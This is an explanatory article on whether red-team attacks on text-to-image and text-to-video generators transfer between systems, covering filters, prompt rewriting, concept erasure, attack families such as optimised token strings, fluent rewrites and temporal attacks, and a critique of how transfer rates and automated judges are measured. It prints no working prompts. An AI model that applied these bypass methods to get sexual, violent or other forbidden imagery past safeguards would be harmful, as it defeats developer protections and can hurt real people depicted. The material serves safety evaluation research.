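# Transfer of red-team attacks between image and video generators

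## What does it mean for an attack to transfer?

A text-to-image generator is a model that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture, and a text-to-video generator turns one into a short clip, often with sound. Companies such as OpenAI and Google sell access to these generators over the internet, while other developers publish their models for anyone to download. Developers forbid certain content, such as sexual imagery, gore and compromising pictures of real people, and build safeguards to stop users from making it. Red-teamers attack these safeguards so that developers learn of gaps before someone exploits them. An attack here is a prompt written to get forbidden content past the safeguards, or a method for producing such prompts.

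An attack transfers when it works on a second system (the target) as well as on the one where the tester found it (the source). Researchers use the word for quite different findings, and to tell them apart one has to know the steps between a prompt and the finished picture.

### From prompt to picture

The generator is one part of a larger system that also includes filters, prompt rewriters and other safeguards. A harmless prompt from Microsoft's documentation, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline", can illustrate the stages.

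The prompt first goes through an input filter, which runs before generation starts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for one of the company's recent image systems, describes two such checks. A language model reads the request and refuses it if it breaks policy. A second model, which can read images as well as text, then inspects everything sent to the generator, and the watercolour request passes both checks.

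Many systems also rewrite the prompt. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a help page for the older OpenAI generator DALL-E 3, shows a six-word prompt about Seattle expanded to more than eighty words, with an unrequested setting sun, Space Needle and Mount Rainier. The rewriter was also given safety guidance meant to steer requests away from public figures, violence and similar content. Microsoft ran it before the content filter, gave users no way to switch it off, and warned that the same prompt could be rewritten differently each time. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar tool for the company's Imagen generators. Users can disable it, but if they leave it on, they see the rewritten text only when their own prompt has fewer than 30 words. OpenAI's current image tool also revises prompts automatically. So the text that reaches the generator may differ from the text a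 tester sent, and the tester can't always see how.

Next, the generator's text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers that steer the picture. *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence in Stable Diffusion, a family of downloadable generators that many academic attack studies use. Stable Diffusion's encoder is called CLIP. The generator starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by CLIP's numbers, and a decoder turns the result into pixels. Stable Diffusion cuts off any prompt after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words), according to *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024), so it would drop the end of Microsoft's eighty-word skyline description. Other generators are built differently. The image generation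 introduced in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) sits inside the company's general-purpose language model.

Last, an output filter checks the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI tested the whole chain with prompts designed to break its rules. With one of the two generators behind Images 2.5, 77.0% of the prompts ended in an acceptable picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have shown the user a forbidden image. The split depends heavily on the subject. For sexual content, the safeguards blocked 89.1% and only 10.4% ended in an acceptable picture, whereas for hateful content 87.7% ended in an acceptable picture. So an attacker who wants sexual images mostly has to get past a block, while one who wants hateful images mostly has to get the generator to draw them at all.

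### What a model at home lacks, and what video adds

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. The download is essentially the text encoder, the generator and the decoder. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) lists the built-in filters of seven video systems and finds none on the prompt or the output in the open-weight Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. Of the commercial services it lists, PixVerse and Seedance filter both, while Hailuo and Kling filter only the output, so a prompt's success on Kling does not show that it would pass an input filter.

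A video system has more to check than an image system. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes filters that scan the prompt, frames of the finished clip, a transcript of its audio and a text description of the scene. *Launching Sora responsibly* explains that OpenAI also set stricter rules for video than for still images because of the added realism, motion and sound. Prompt rewriting also differs for video. The rewriter described in Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* can add camera movements, a transcription and sound effects when a user asks only for a cat reading a book.

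*Towards Understanding Unsafe Video Generation* (Pang, Xiong et al., 2024) found that most video generators of the time were built from an image generator, usually Stable Diffusion. Their makers froze the layers that handle the look of a single frame, added new layers for motion, and trained only the new layers on video. The safeguards are also related in at least one case, since OpenAI drew on its safety work for DALL-E when it built those of the first Sora (*Sora System Card*). For both reasons, one might expect image attacks to carry over to video generators, but this needs testing.

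### Concept erasure

Without filters, the only protection is what the developer built into the generator. Stability AI retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on data without harmful images, which is expensive. Concept erasure, a cheaper substitute, retrains or steers an existing generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing. The motive, according to *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), is that prompt filters are brittle when users change the wording. Researchers often test erasure on harmless targets such as parachutes, garbage trucks or the style of Van Gogh.

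Some concept-erasure methods train the generator further to suppress a concept. Others compute new weights in a single calculation, without a training loop; *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions one that scales to over 1,000 simultaneous edits. Others leave the weights unchanged and steer each image away from the concept as it is generated.

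Researchers disagree about how thoroughly these methods remove a concept. If a generator draws something else when asked for a dog, it may have lost the ability to draw one, or it may still be able to but have been steered away from doing so. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) examines this distinction by testing seven erasure methods on ten objects and three art styles. After one popular weight edit, an image classifier recognised the erased concept in 4.4% of pictures made from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when the researchers searched by computer for an input that would bring it back. A harsher method, which trains the generator directly against the concept, stayed at 0.6% in both tests, but the classifier recognised unrelated subjects in only 52.2% of its pictures, compared with 75.0% for the gentler edit. *Motion Concept Unlearning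 in Video Diffusion Models* (2026) also notes recent doubts about whether erased concepts are gone or only dormant.

Erasure in video can fail for only part of a clip. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, show clips in which an erased parachute is absent for most of the sequence but reappears for a few frames in the middle. An average over the whole clip hides this. They erased sixteen concepts at once from the video generator Wan2.1 and reduced recognition of the erased objects to 4.9%, from 77.8% before editing and 15.5% with the best earlier method. Defences can also fail to transfer, since most of the target survived when they applied erasure methods designed for image generators to a video generator.

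### Why testers reuse attacks

Chin and colleagues observe that human red-teaming is costly and inconsistent. Automation reduces the cost but doesn't eliminate it, since some automated attacks make repeated paid queries to a commercial language model and others keep several large models running at once.

Developers therefore keep the attacks their testers find. For the image generator in GPT-4o, OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of manual red-team conversations into an automatic test of its safeguards. With filters alone, 95.5% of cases ended without forbidden output. Adding refusals by the chat model raised that to 97.1%, but the share of permitted requests that went through fell from 94.1% to 85.6%. In a similar test of Sora 2, OpenAI fed the collected prompts to a version of the generator built to comply with everything, then checked how much of the resulting material its filters caught.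 It also ran one fixed set of hostile prompts on Images 2.5 and its predecessor, Images 2.0. On Images 2.5, 1.09% got through, compared with 1.64% on Images 2.0, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Each test takes more resources for video than for images, because clips need far more computing power to generate and a person or a program has to watch them. Pang and colleagues recruited 600 people to label 2,112 generated videos and could use the answers of 403, each of whom viewed 30 clips.

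The systems keep changing. Microsoft retired DALL-E 3 in March 2026, and existing installations on its service stopped working, so nobody can repeat an old attack there. OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) on April 21, 2026, and has since published one for Images 2.5. Its list of safety documents, *Deployment safety*, now has an entry for Images 2.6. Chen and colleagues warn, in discussing their own results, that commercial video services may also replace a model or a filter without telling anyone. Testers would save a great deal of work if they could rely on attacks written for earlier systems.

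### Three families of attack

An *optimised token string* is text found by a computer search. It can look like gibberish to a person and still lead the text encoder to produce numbers close to those for a forbidden request. Some searches need access to the inside of the generator under attack. Others tune the string on a substitute text encoder and rely on the target's encoder behaving similarly, so they depend on transfer from the start.

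Strings of this kind are easy to spot. Chin and colleagues measured the perplexity of the strangest stretch of each prompt, which is roughly how unlikely that text is under a statistical model of language. Prompts written by ordinary users averaged about 14,000, while those from Ring-A-Bell, an attack that uses a stand-in encoder, averaged about 758,000.

A *fluent rewrite* expresses the forbidden request in ordinary language, and a language model usually writes it. The attack relies on filters reacting to explicit words and familiar phrasings while the generator responds to the meaning that remains. Chin and colleagues' own rewrites, which a language model writes using past successes as examples, scored about 6,600 on the same perplexity measure, lower than the human prompts.

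Jiang and colleagues compared the two families on 100 sexual prompts. A filter that looks for forbidden keywords let through 90 of the rewrites produced by an ordinary language model, 45 strings from an attack called MMA-Diffusion and 9 from Ring-A-Bell. It also let through 31 of the undisguised prompts, so Ring-A-Bell did worse than no disguise. A filter that compares the prompt's encoding with those of known unsafe prompts let through 24 rewrites and no strings from either attack. These counts cover only whether prompts passed the filter, not whether the generator then produced a forbidden picture.

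A *temporal attack* is possible only with video, because the harm arises from the sequence of events rather than from any single moment the prompt describes. Video generators fill in what happens between the moments a prompt mentions, so Chen and colleagues leave part of the action out of the prompt. Across four commercial services, 52% of their attempts produced a video that a language model judged unsafe after inspecting sampled frames.

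Their attack also softens explicit words, though, as attacks in the second family do. Without the softening, success dropped to 21%. Without the temporal part, it dropped to 15%, below the roughly 32% that open requests achieved on the same services (in a somewhat larger sample). So the softened wording alone seems to have worked worse than no disguise. Chen and colleagues do not explain this, but perhaps the vaguer words produced tamer videos.

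### Replay, re-run and recurring weakness

Suppose the developers of an image generator and a video generator have each erased parachutes from their model. A tester finds a prompt that makes the image generator produce parachutes again, pastes it into the video generator, and gets a clip of a parachute. Reusing a prompt unchanged in this way is *replay*. It takes one generation per prompt, and it is probably what most people imagine when they hear that an attack transfers.

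In a *re-run*, the tester keeps the attack procedure but not the prompt it produced. If the procedure was to have a language model reword the request, look at the result and try again, the tester repeats that whole search against the video generator and ends up with a different prompt. Success shows that the procedure works on both generators, but the tester would have learned as much about the video generator without ever attacking the image generator.

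The third finding is a *recurring weakness*, where the same sort of gap appears in both generators even if no prompt or procedure carries over. For example, the parachute may return in the image generator when the tester supplies a half-finished picture to complete, and in the video generator for a few frames mid-clip. When Lu and colleagues gave an edited image generator pictures that the original had begun, Van Gogh's style came back after as few as 5 of the 50 steps. Li and colleagues show video frames in which the parachute returns. The resemblance suggests that both generators could still draw what they were supposed to have lost, but two different faults could also produce it.

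Published studies often mix these meanings. Chin and colleagues did a re-run when they applied their method afresh to six safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion, where it succeeded on between 17.6% and 57.4% of the nudity requests. They then did a replay, sending prompts that had defeated four of those versions unchanged to commercial systems. From the replay they conclude that a red-teaming campaign builds a "playbook that transfers to new defenses". But their playbook is a store of past successes from which a language model learns to write new attacks. The replay didn't use it to write any, so it showed only that some finished prompts also worked on commercial systems.

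Chen and colleagues credit the temporal attack with "strong transferability" because it beat its rivals on average on all four commercial services. Their procedure rewrites each request without consulting any video system, so no service was the source of the attack. They found that the same procedure works on several services, but they did not use a success on PixVerse to predict one on Kling.

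## How is transfer measured, and what can a transfer rate hide?

Chin and colleagues back their claim about a transferable playbook with percentages, and Chen and colleagues do the same for "strong transferability", but the percentages measure different things. Researchers use at least four measures of transfer, and the same test results can look impressive under one but not another.

### Four figures

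Call the source A and the target B. A prompt works on a system if it gets past the safeguards and a judge (a classifier, a language model or a person) decides that the output is unsafe. The simplest figure is the success rate on the target:

success rate on B = prompts that work on B ÷ prompts sent to B

*TYPO* (2026), a study of typographic attacks on commercial image generators, measures replay this way, with a separate success rate for each target.

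The transfer rate counts only the prompts that worked on the source:

transfer rate from A to B = prompts that work on both A and B ÷ prompts that work on A

To learn whether success on generator A predicts success on generator B, a tester has to test B with both the prompts that succeeded on A and those that failed. Suppose 60 of 200 prompts succeed on A, and 24 of those 60 also succeed on B, giving a transfer rate of 40%. If 56 of the 140 prompts that failed on A succeed on B, that is also 40%, so success on A doesn't predict success on B. Chin and colleagues replayed only the successful ones among their own prompts.

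A stricter figure asks how many prompts work everywhere:

universal share = prompts that work on every system tested ÷ prompts that work on A

Chin and colleagues call a prompt "Universal" if it succeeds on every model tested. Between about 5% and 20% qualified, depending on the source model and the kind of content. Testing more models can only lower this share or leave it unchanged, so a universal share across four models is not comparable with one across ten.

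None of these figures shows whether the disguise was needed. For that, the tester has to send plain prompts, meaning open requests for the same content:

gain on B = success rate of attack prompts on B − success rate of plain prompts on B

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, a tester takes the 60 prompts that succeeded against A and replays them on B and on a third system, C. The tester then sends B and C the plain versions of the same 60 requests.

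| | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts that work | 24 of 60 (40%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Plain versions that work | 21 of 60 (35%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |
| Gain over plain prompts | 5 points | 28.3 points |

B has the higher transfer rate and is the less safe system, but the attack has more effect on C. B already produces the forbidden content for 21 people who ask for it without the attack, so the attack adds only three successes there, compared with 17 on C.

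The gain is a net figure, because the 21 requests that work openly on B may not all be among the 24 that work in disguise. If only 15 requests work both ways, the disguise made nine more requests work and stopped six from working. Readers can see this only if a study publishes results for each request, not just two averages. The two transfer rates also do not determine the universal share. Of the 60 prompts, 24 work on B and 18 work on C, so the number that work on both could be anywhere from zero to 18.

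Chen and colleagues include plain prompts in their comparison, but Chin and colleagues give no plain-prompt rate for the systems in their replay. Before the experiment, Chin and colleagues discarded every request that already worked on any of their six safeguarded models, which left 466 of 854 nudity requests and 216 of 723 violence requests. Plain prompts therefore score zero on the source models, but the same requests might often work on a target with weaker safeguards.

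The definition of success can also artificially lower the baseline. *TEAR* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2025), a study of temporal attacks, searches for prompts that text classifiers judge safe but that produce unsafe videos. This is a sensible aim for a search, but it would mislead as a scoring rule for plain prompts, because an open request for gore would count as a failure even if the system produced the gore. Plain prompts would score close to zero on every system, so almost any attack would show a large gain.

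### How many tries does a prompt get?

Image generators start from random noise, so one prompt yields a different picture each time. Chin and colleagues generate three pictures per attack prompt and count a success if any of them is unsafe. If each picture is unsafe with probability p, the chance of at least one unsafe picture in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 15% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 39%. A study that scored single pictures would report 15% for the same prompts on the same system.

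Counting a prompt as successful if any of three tries works inflates the rate only when some prompts work inconsistently. If 15% of prompts always work and the rest never do, the rate is 15% under either rule. The any-of-three rule therefore favours attacks that work occasionally over those that work reliably. To check this, Chin and colleagues generated five pictures for each successful prompt. Rival attacks mostly produced one or two unsafe pictures out of five, while their own attack more often produced three or more. A stricter rule would probably have widened their lead.

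Randomness also lowers transfer rates, and the drop is easy to misread. Of the earlier prompts whose pictures are each unsafe 15% of the time, 39% succeed in a first round on A. If the tester sends those winners back to A for a second round, only 39% of them succeed again, because all the prompts had the same chance of success and the winners were just lucky. The "transfer rate" from A to A is therefore 39%, about the same as the 40% from A to B in the example. A low transfer rate may reflect only luck on the source, with no difference between the systems. Replaying the winners on the source would show how much of the drop is due to luck.

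Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examine the same problem in attacks on language models. In one published comparison, a new attack got 392 outputs per request and the attack it was compared with got one. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. They also sent undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight language model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers more varied, and got at least one harmful answer for 83% of the requests. This repetition alone came close to the 88% that the best of 17 attacks had reached on that model in an earlier study, which used a slightly different judge.

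Plain prompts need as many tries as the attack gets, or the measured gain will mostly reflect the extra tries. Rewriting a prompt counts as a try, as does generating another picture from the same prompt. On one safeguarded model, Chin and colleagues' success rate rose from 27% to 57% when their method could try several rewrites of each request instead of one. Replay has the same problem. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), transfer to the language model GPT-4o was 28–42% with one prompt per request and 78–94% with every prompt the search had collected.

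### From frames to a verdict on a video

Chen and colleagues sample a frame every half second from five-second clips, which gives ten frames, and call the video unsafe if GPT-4o flags any of them. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2% of harmless frames and its errors were independent, it would flag 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, of harmless videos. Neighbouring frames look alike, so errors probably cluster in the same videos, which would make the true figure lower, though still above 2%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may be too harsh on borderline clips and that it can miss unsafe content that appears only between sampled frames.

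*T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead scores each clip as a whole. The benchmark contains 4,400 prompts in 12 categories, with four videos generated per prompt. GPT-4 is shown one frame per second of a video, all together, and gives the clip a single score. A video that scores above 50% counts as unsafe. This keeps errors on individual frames from adding up over longer clips. The commercial generator Pika made three-second clips and the open-weight Open-Sora made sixteen-second ones, so scoring each frame separately would have made Open-Sora look more dangerous because its clips were longer. With a 2% error rate per frame, and a clip counted as unsafe if any frame was flagged, a judge would have wrongly flagged 6% of harmless Pika clips and 28% of harmless Open-Sora clips.

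Showing the frames together also lets the judge see their order. One of the benchmark's examples is a billboard that displays an obscenity in two halves, one after the other. Neither half is offensive on its own, so a judge that looks at one frame at a time will probably pass the video. Chen and colleagues study temporal attacks, but their rule can catch only a harmful moment that the generator filled in, not harm that exists only in the sequence. *T2VSafetyBench* samples more slowly, with frames a second apart, so it could easily miss an erased parachute that returns for a few frames, as in the clips that Li and colleagues describe.

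### Did the system produce what the prompt asked for?

An attack can produce an unsafe picture that has nothing to do with the request. If a tester asks for a particular violent scene and gets an unrelated nude, the safeguards have failed, but the attacker hasn't got what they wanted. Chen and colleagues would count this as a success, because their definition requires only that the system accept the prompt and produce an unsafe video.

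Chin and colleagues add a semantic check. They generate one picture from the original request and another from the attack prompt, convert both into lists of numbers with a model called ImageBind, and count the attack as a success only if the lists have a similarity of at least 0.7, where the maximum is 1. With this check, the success rate of PEZ, an attack that optimises tokens, fell from 72.75% to 9.87%.

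The paper's text attributes this result to ESD, a version of Stable Diffusion retrained to erase a concept, but the result almost certainly comes from SLD-MAX, which steers each picture away from harmful content during generation. The main results table lists 9.87% for SLD-MAX and 1.07% for ESD. The same sentence in the text reports that Chin and colleagues' own method fell from 80.19% to 57.37%, and 57.37% is also the table's figure for SLD-MAX. On SLD-MAX, about six in seven of PEZ's apparent successes were unsafe pictures that did not resemble the requested scene closely enough.

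The success rate depends heavily on the threshold chosen. On ESD, Chin and colleagues' success rate was 67.38% with a threshold of 0.5, 49.79% at 0.7, 14.38% at 0.8 and 1.93% at 0.9. To justify 0.7, they asked 98 people to rate the similarity of harmless picture pairs on a scale from 1 to 3. The average rating was 1.92 at a threshold of 0.6 and 2.72 at 0.7, which is a good reason not to go below 0.7. But the average rose only to 2.87 at 0.8, so people saw little difference between pairs at 0.7 and 0.8, even though raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the success rate by 35 points.

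The check compares an attack's unsafe picture with the harmless one that the model drew when the original request failed to beat the safeguards. The attack passes if the two look alike. This tests whether the attack kept the original scene, but Chin and colleagues concede that it can't confirm that the attack kept the harmful intent. They therefore had GPT-4o compare 100 of their unsafe pictures with the original requests. By its scores, 95 showed the specific harm that the request described.

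### How far to trust the judge

Every figure so far depends on a judge that makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for their effect on a success rate. Let s be the true share of unsafe outputs, c the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured rate = c × s + f × (1 − s)

To compare two systems fairly, a judge must miss unsafe outputs at the same rate on both and wrongly flag harmless ones at the same rate on both. Equal overall accuracy is not enough. In one example, half of each system's outputs are unsafe and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet it labels 46% of the first system's outputs unsafe and 60% of the second's. This happens if the judge catches 76% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first system, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on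 the second.

The gain over plain prompts is less exposed to this. Subtract the plain-prompt rate from the attack rate on the same system, and the wrongly flagged outputs partly cancel:

measured gain = (c − f) × true gain

With the second system's error rates, the 28-point gain on C would shrink to 17 points. The formula assumes that the judge is wrong equally often on attack and plain outputs, which may be false. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that unreadable attack strings make language models produce odd answers that judges mistake for harmful ones. *T2VSafetyBench* gives GPT-4 the prompt along with the frames and instructs it to judge only the frames. An explicit prompt might still push it towards "unsafe", which would make plain prompts look more successful than they are.

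Miao and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of 60 volunteers, at least three of whom watched each video in full. The correlation between the two sets of judgments was 0.89 for temporal risk, 0.88 for copyright and 0.85 for pornography, but only 0.68 for illegal activities and 0.60 for disturbing content. Miao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is reasonable for large-scale evaluation.

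The correlation overstates how closely GPT-4 and the volunteers agree in some categories, because two sets of scores can rise and fall together at quite different levels. For disturbing content, GPT-4 rated 73.4% of Pika's videos and 93.0% of Open-Sora's as unsafe, while the volunteers rated Pika worse, at 97.8% to Open-Sora's 83.2%. The ranking also flipped for political sensitivity. GPT-4 rated Stable Video Diffusion worse than the commercial generator Gen2, at 70.2% to 59.3%, while the volunteers rated Gen2 worse, at 67.2% to 49.6%. Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 doesn't fully recognize what frightens people when there is no gore on screen.

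Newer judges may do better. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), a study of attacks on image generators, reports that GPT-4o and three volunteers agreed on 92.5% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such figures also depend on which cases are included. In *When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025), three authors labelled the pictures and kept a label only when all three agreed. This discards the pictures people disagree on, which are probably also the hardest for an automated judge to label.

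An overall agreement figure also can't show whether the judge treats two systems or two attacks alike. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) shows how to check this, though for attacks on models that read images and answer in text. A human annotator labelled 250 outputs, with extra borderline cases, across four test conditions. Kappa between the human and the judge ranged from 0.50 to 0.68 across the conditions. Using the human's labels instead of the judge's would have changed the success rates by −3 to +7 points, too little to reverse any of the paper's main rankings. A transfer study could compare human and judge labels in the same way for each target, and separately for attack prompts and plain prompts.

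### Which prompts, how many, and when

Some prompts in test sets don't break developers' rules. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a well-known language-model study and found that they included questions about how to use adult dating apps. Of ten prompts in the political category, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. Image and video tests have the same problem. *T2VSafetyBench* counts a video of friends sharing a bucket of fried chicken as unsafe if the restaurant's logo is visible. Developers' rules on such content differ, so a test can count a prompt as transferring to a system even if it doesn't break that system's rules.

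Test sets may also mix plain prompts with attacks. Of the 4,400 prompts in *T2VSafetyBench*, 845 came from attack methods, so the full set would make a poor plain-prompt baseline. Chen and colleagues removed these before drawing 50 prompts for each of 14 categories, 700 in all.

With 50 prompts, each result moves the rate by two points, and a measured 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Averaging over all 700 prompts narrows the margin to about four points either way. Even so, Chen and colleagues' one-point lead over their closest rival on Seedance could easily be chance, while their 12-point lead on Hailuo is unlikely to be. In the worked example, the 95% ranges are about 29–53% for B and 20–43% for C, so 60 prompts are enough to show that the attack helps on C, but not that B has the higher transfer rate.

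Some published comparisons use even fewer cases. When Miao and colleagues compare attack methods on pornography, all their percentages are multiples of one thirteenth, one fourteenth or one sixteenth, which suggests 13 to 16 cases per method. Sometimes the number of prompts is unclear. Chin and colleagues list 128 prompts for their replay, but their rates of 35.58% on DALL-E 3 and 41.35% on Midjourney match 37 and 43 successes out of 104. No whole number of successes out of 128 gives either rate, and they don't explain the difference. If the other 24 prompts were refused and left out of the count, including them would lower the rates to 29% and 34%.

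Unannounced changes to commercial systems can also distort a transfer rate, and a larger sample can't fix this. If a tester finds prompts on A in March and replays them on B in June, a poor result could mean that the attack doesn't carry over or that B's developer tightened a filter in May. Sending B the same plain prompts on both dates would help, because a clear shift in their success rate would show that the system had changed. Re-sending the winning prompts to A on the day of the replay would also help. Chen and colleagues name the versions they attacked, such as Kling 2.1 Master, but a version name identifies only the generator, so it doesn't show which filters were in use during the test.

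## Do prompts found on open image models work on other image systems?

A prompt is most likely to transfer when the source and target are copies of one generator with different safeguards. The copies share most of their weights, so if the prompt fails on the second copy, the safeguard is probably the reason. Chin and colleagues tested this easy case before they sent any prompts to a commercial service.

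### Between safeguarded copies of one model

The attack, called ICER, starts from a request for which a safeguarded model drew only a harmless picture. A small language model rewrites the request in fluent English, and the safeguarded model draws the new version. ICER checks that the two pictures show roughly the same scene, and a classifier scores the new one for nudity or violence. ICER stores rewrites that score well as examples and shows the language model a few of them before each new attempt. It tracks how often each example has led to a success and mostly picks those with a good record, but sometimes tries others, a method known as Thompson sampling. The "experience replay" in the paper's title refers to this reuse of examples, not to resending a finished prompt.

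ICER needs only the images a model returns. Some other attacks, such as P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, tune their prompts using the model's internal calculations, which a commercial service would not expose.

The main experiment used six safeguarded versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, and Chin and colleagues replayed prompts between four of them. Two are the retrained ESD and the steered SLD-MAX. The third, Receler, adds small trained modules to erase a concept, and the fourth, AdvUnlearn, retrains the text encoder while exposing it to attack prompts. Each table cell gives the percentage of prompts that worked, first for nudity and then for violence. The last column shows how many requests ICER got through when it attacked each model afresh.

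| Replayed on | Found on ESD | Found on SLD-MAX | Found on Receler | Found on AdvUnlearn | Fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | 46 / 59 | 40 / 63 | 34 / 40 | 49 / 62 |
| SLD-MAX | 54 / 41 | – | 50 / 45 | 45 / 34 | 57 / 45 |
| Receler | 32 / 48 | 31 / 52 | – | 25 / 35 | 36 / 43 |
| AdvUnlearn | 17 / 23 | 22 / 22 | 13 / 23 | – | 18 / 23 |
| All four | 8 / 6 | 8 / 12 | 11 / 5 | 14 / 20 | |

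SLD-MAX was the most vulnerable to nudity prompts, with 45–54% of those found on the other models working on it. ESD was the most vulnerable to violence prompts, at 40–63%. At most 14% of nudity prompts and 20% of violence prompts worked on every model.

Prompts that worked on one model probably have some advantage on another, even though the replay rates for each target are close to the rate of a fresh attack on it. On AdvUnlearn, for example, 13–22% of replayed nudity prompts worked, and a fresh attack succeeded on 18% of requests. But a fresh attack gets many rewrites per request and needs only one of them to work. When ICER could try only one rewrite at a time, it beat SLD-MAX on about 27% of requests, compared with 45–54% for replayed prompts. The size of the advantage depends on how many tries each replayed prompt got, and Chin and colleagues say only that they used their several-attempt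 setting.

They also conclude that prompts which overcome a stronger safeguard are more robust, because those found on AdvUnlearn were the most likely to work on all four models. This is mostly a result of how they count. To work on all four, a prompt found on ESD must also get past AdvUnlearn, the hardest of them, which a prompt found on AdvUnlearn has already done. But on each of the other three models, and for both kinds of content, the AdvUnlearn prompts worked less often than prompts from either of the other two sources.

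AdvUnlearn may not be the best place to look for universal prompts. If the samples were the smallest that fit the nudity percentages, ESD supplied 24 universal prompts out of 300, SLD-MAX 27 out of 330, and Receler 28 out of 252. AdvUnlearn, the hardest model, would have supplied the fewest, 19 out of 132.

### From Stable Diffusion to five other systems

Chin and colleagues then replayed universal nudity prompts on five systems with different generators. SDXL and SD3, both later Stable Diffusion models, and FLUX, from Black Forest Labs, are open-weight. DALL·E 3 and Midjourney are commercial services. They also replayed prompts from six rival attacks. The table shows the percentage that worked.

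| Attack | Prompts | FLUX | SD3 | SDXL | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 61 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 8 | 3 |
| P4D | 272 | 88 | 87 | 94 | 11 | 22 |
| PEZ | 150 | 65 | 76 | 75 | 16 | 4 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 159 | 61 | 51 | 57 | 8 | 23 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 150 | 60 | 55 | 59 | 8 | 12 |
| SneakyPrompt | 188 | 53 | 46 | 54 | 9 | 20 |
| ICER | 128 | 100 | 80 | 87 | 36 | 41 |

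Ring-A-Bell's optimised token strings were the best or joint best on every open model but the worst on Midjourney, where 2 of 61 worked. ICER's fluent rewrites did far better than any rival on both commercial services. Chin and colleagues attribute this to moderation systems catching unnatural text more easily. The large drop from open to commercial systems is hard to dispute because it appears for all seven attacks, but ICER's lead over its rivals is less certain.

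One problem is that each of ICER's 128 prompts had already bypassed four safeguards. Chin and colleagues don't say how they chose the rival methods' prompts, but those prompts cannot have met the same standard. In the main experiment, no Ring-A-Bell prompt produced nudity on Receler while keeping the original scene, so none of its 61 prompts in the replay could have qualified. MMA-Diffusion bypassed AdvUnlearn on only 4 of 466 requests, yet the replay included 150 of its prompts. The comparison therefore sets ICER's best prompts against a broader sample from its rivals. Only 8–14% of ICER's successful nudity prompts were universal, and a typical one might do much worse on DALL·E 3. The abstract nevertheless reports that over 30% of "generated prompts" transfer to commercial systems.

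ICER's commercial results appear to be missing 24 of the 128 prompts. There is no such gap in the rivals' commercial results, apart from one small rounding difference, or in ICER's results on SD3 and SDXL, which fit 102 and 111 successes out of 128. If all 24 failed, ICER would still be clearly ahead of PEZ, the runner-up on DALL·E 3 with 16%, but its lead over UnlearnDiffAtk on Midjourney would shrink to about ten points, roughly the margin of error. The number 128 is also puzzling, because the universal prompts inferred from the first table add up to only 98.

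The replay rates also seem to count any nude picture, even if it doesn't match the request. PEZ scored 65–76% on the open models, but when Chin and colleagues required the scene to stay the same, PEZ never exceeded 10% for nudity on a safeguarded model.

The comparison depends heavily on whether the open models had filters. Chin and colleagues don't say, but they contrast these models with the moderated commercial services, which implies that the open models had none. They separately tested one filter, the image checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.4. With the checker on, ICER's success rate in a fresh attack fell from 84% to 73%, and UnlearnDiffAtk's fell from 90% to 57%. These drops are much smaller than the gap between open models and commercial services, so a single output filter of this kind would not explain that gap.

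### The same attacks with filters switched on

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these attacks on open generators behind filters. It used 400 forbidden requests covering sex, violence, hate, illegal activity and other subjects, and seven generators, from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX. For every generator, the language model GPT-4o-mini checked the prompt and the same image classifier checked the picture. People then checked whether the pictures that got through were harmful. The table gives the lowest and highest rates across the seven generators.

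| Attack | Passed both filters | Harmful according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.75% | 0–0.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4–5% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.25–5.5% |
| DACA | 54–58.5% | 4.25–8% |

Ring-A-Bell worked on all 61 prompts when Chin and colleagues tested it on FLUX, but on only 2 of 400 when Jin and colleagues tested it on FLUX with filters. The two tests used different requests, and only one was limited to nudity. Even so, the filters are the obvious explanation for such a large difference, since they blocked more than 99% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts.

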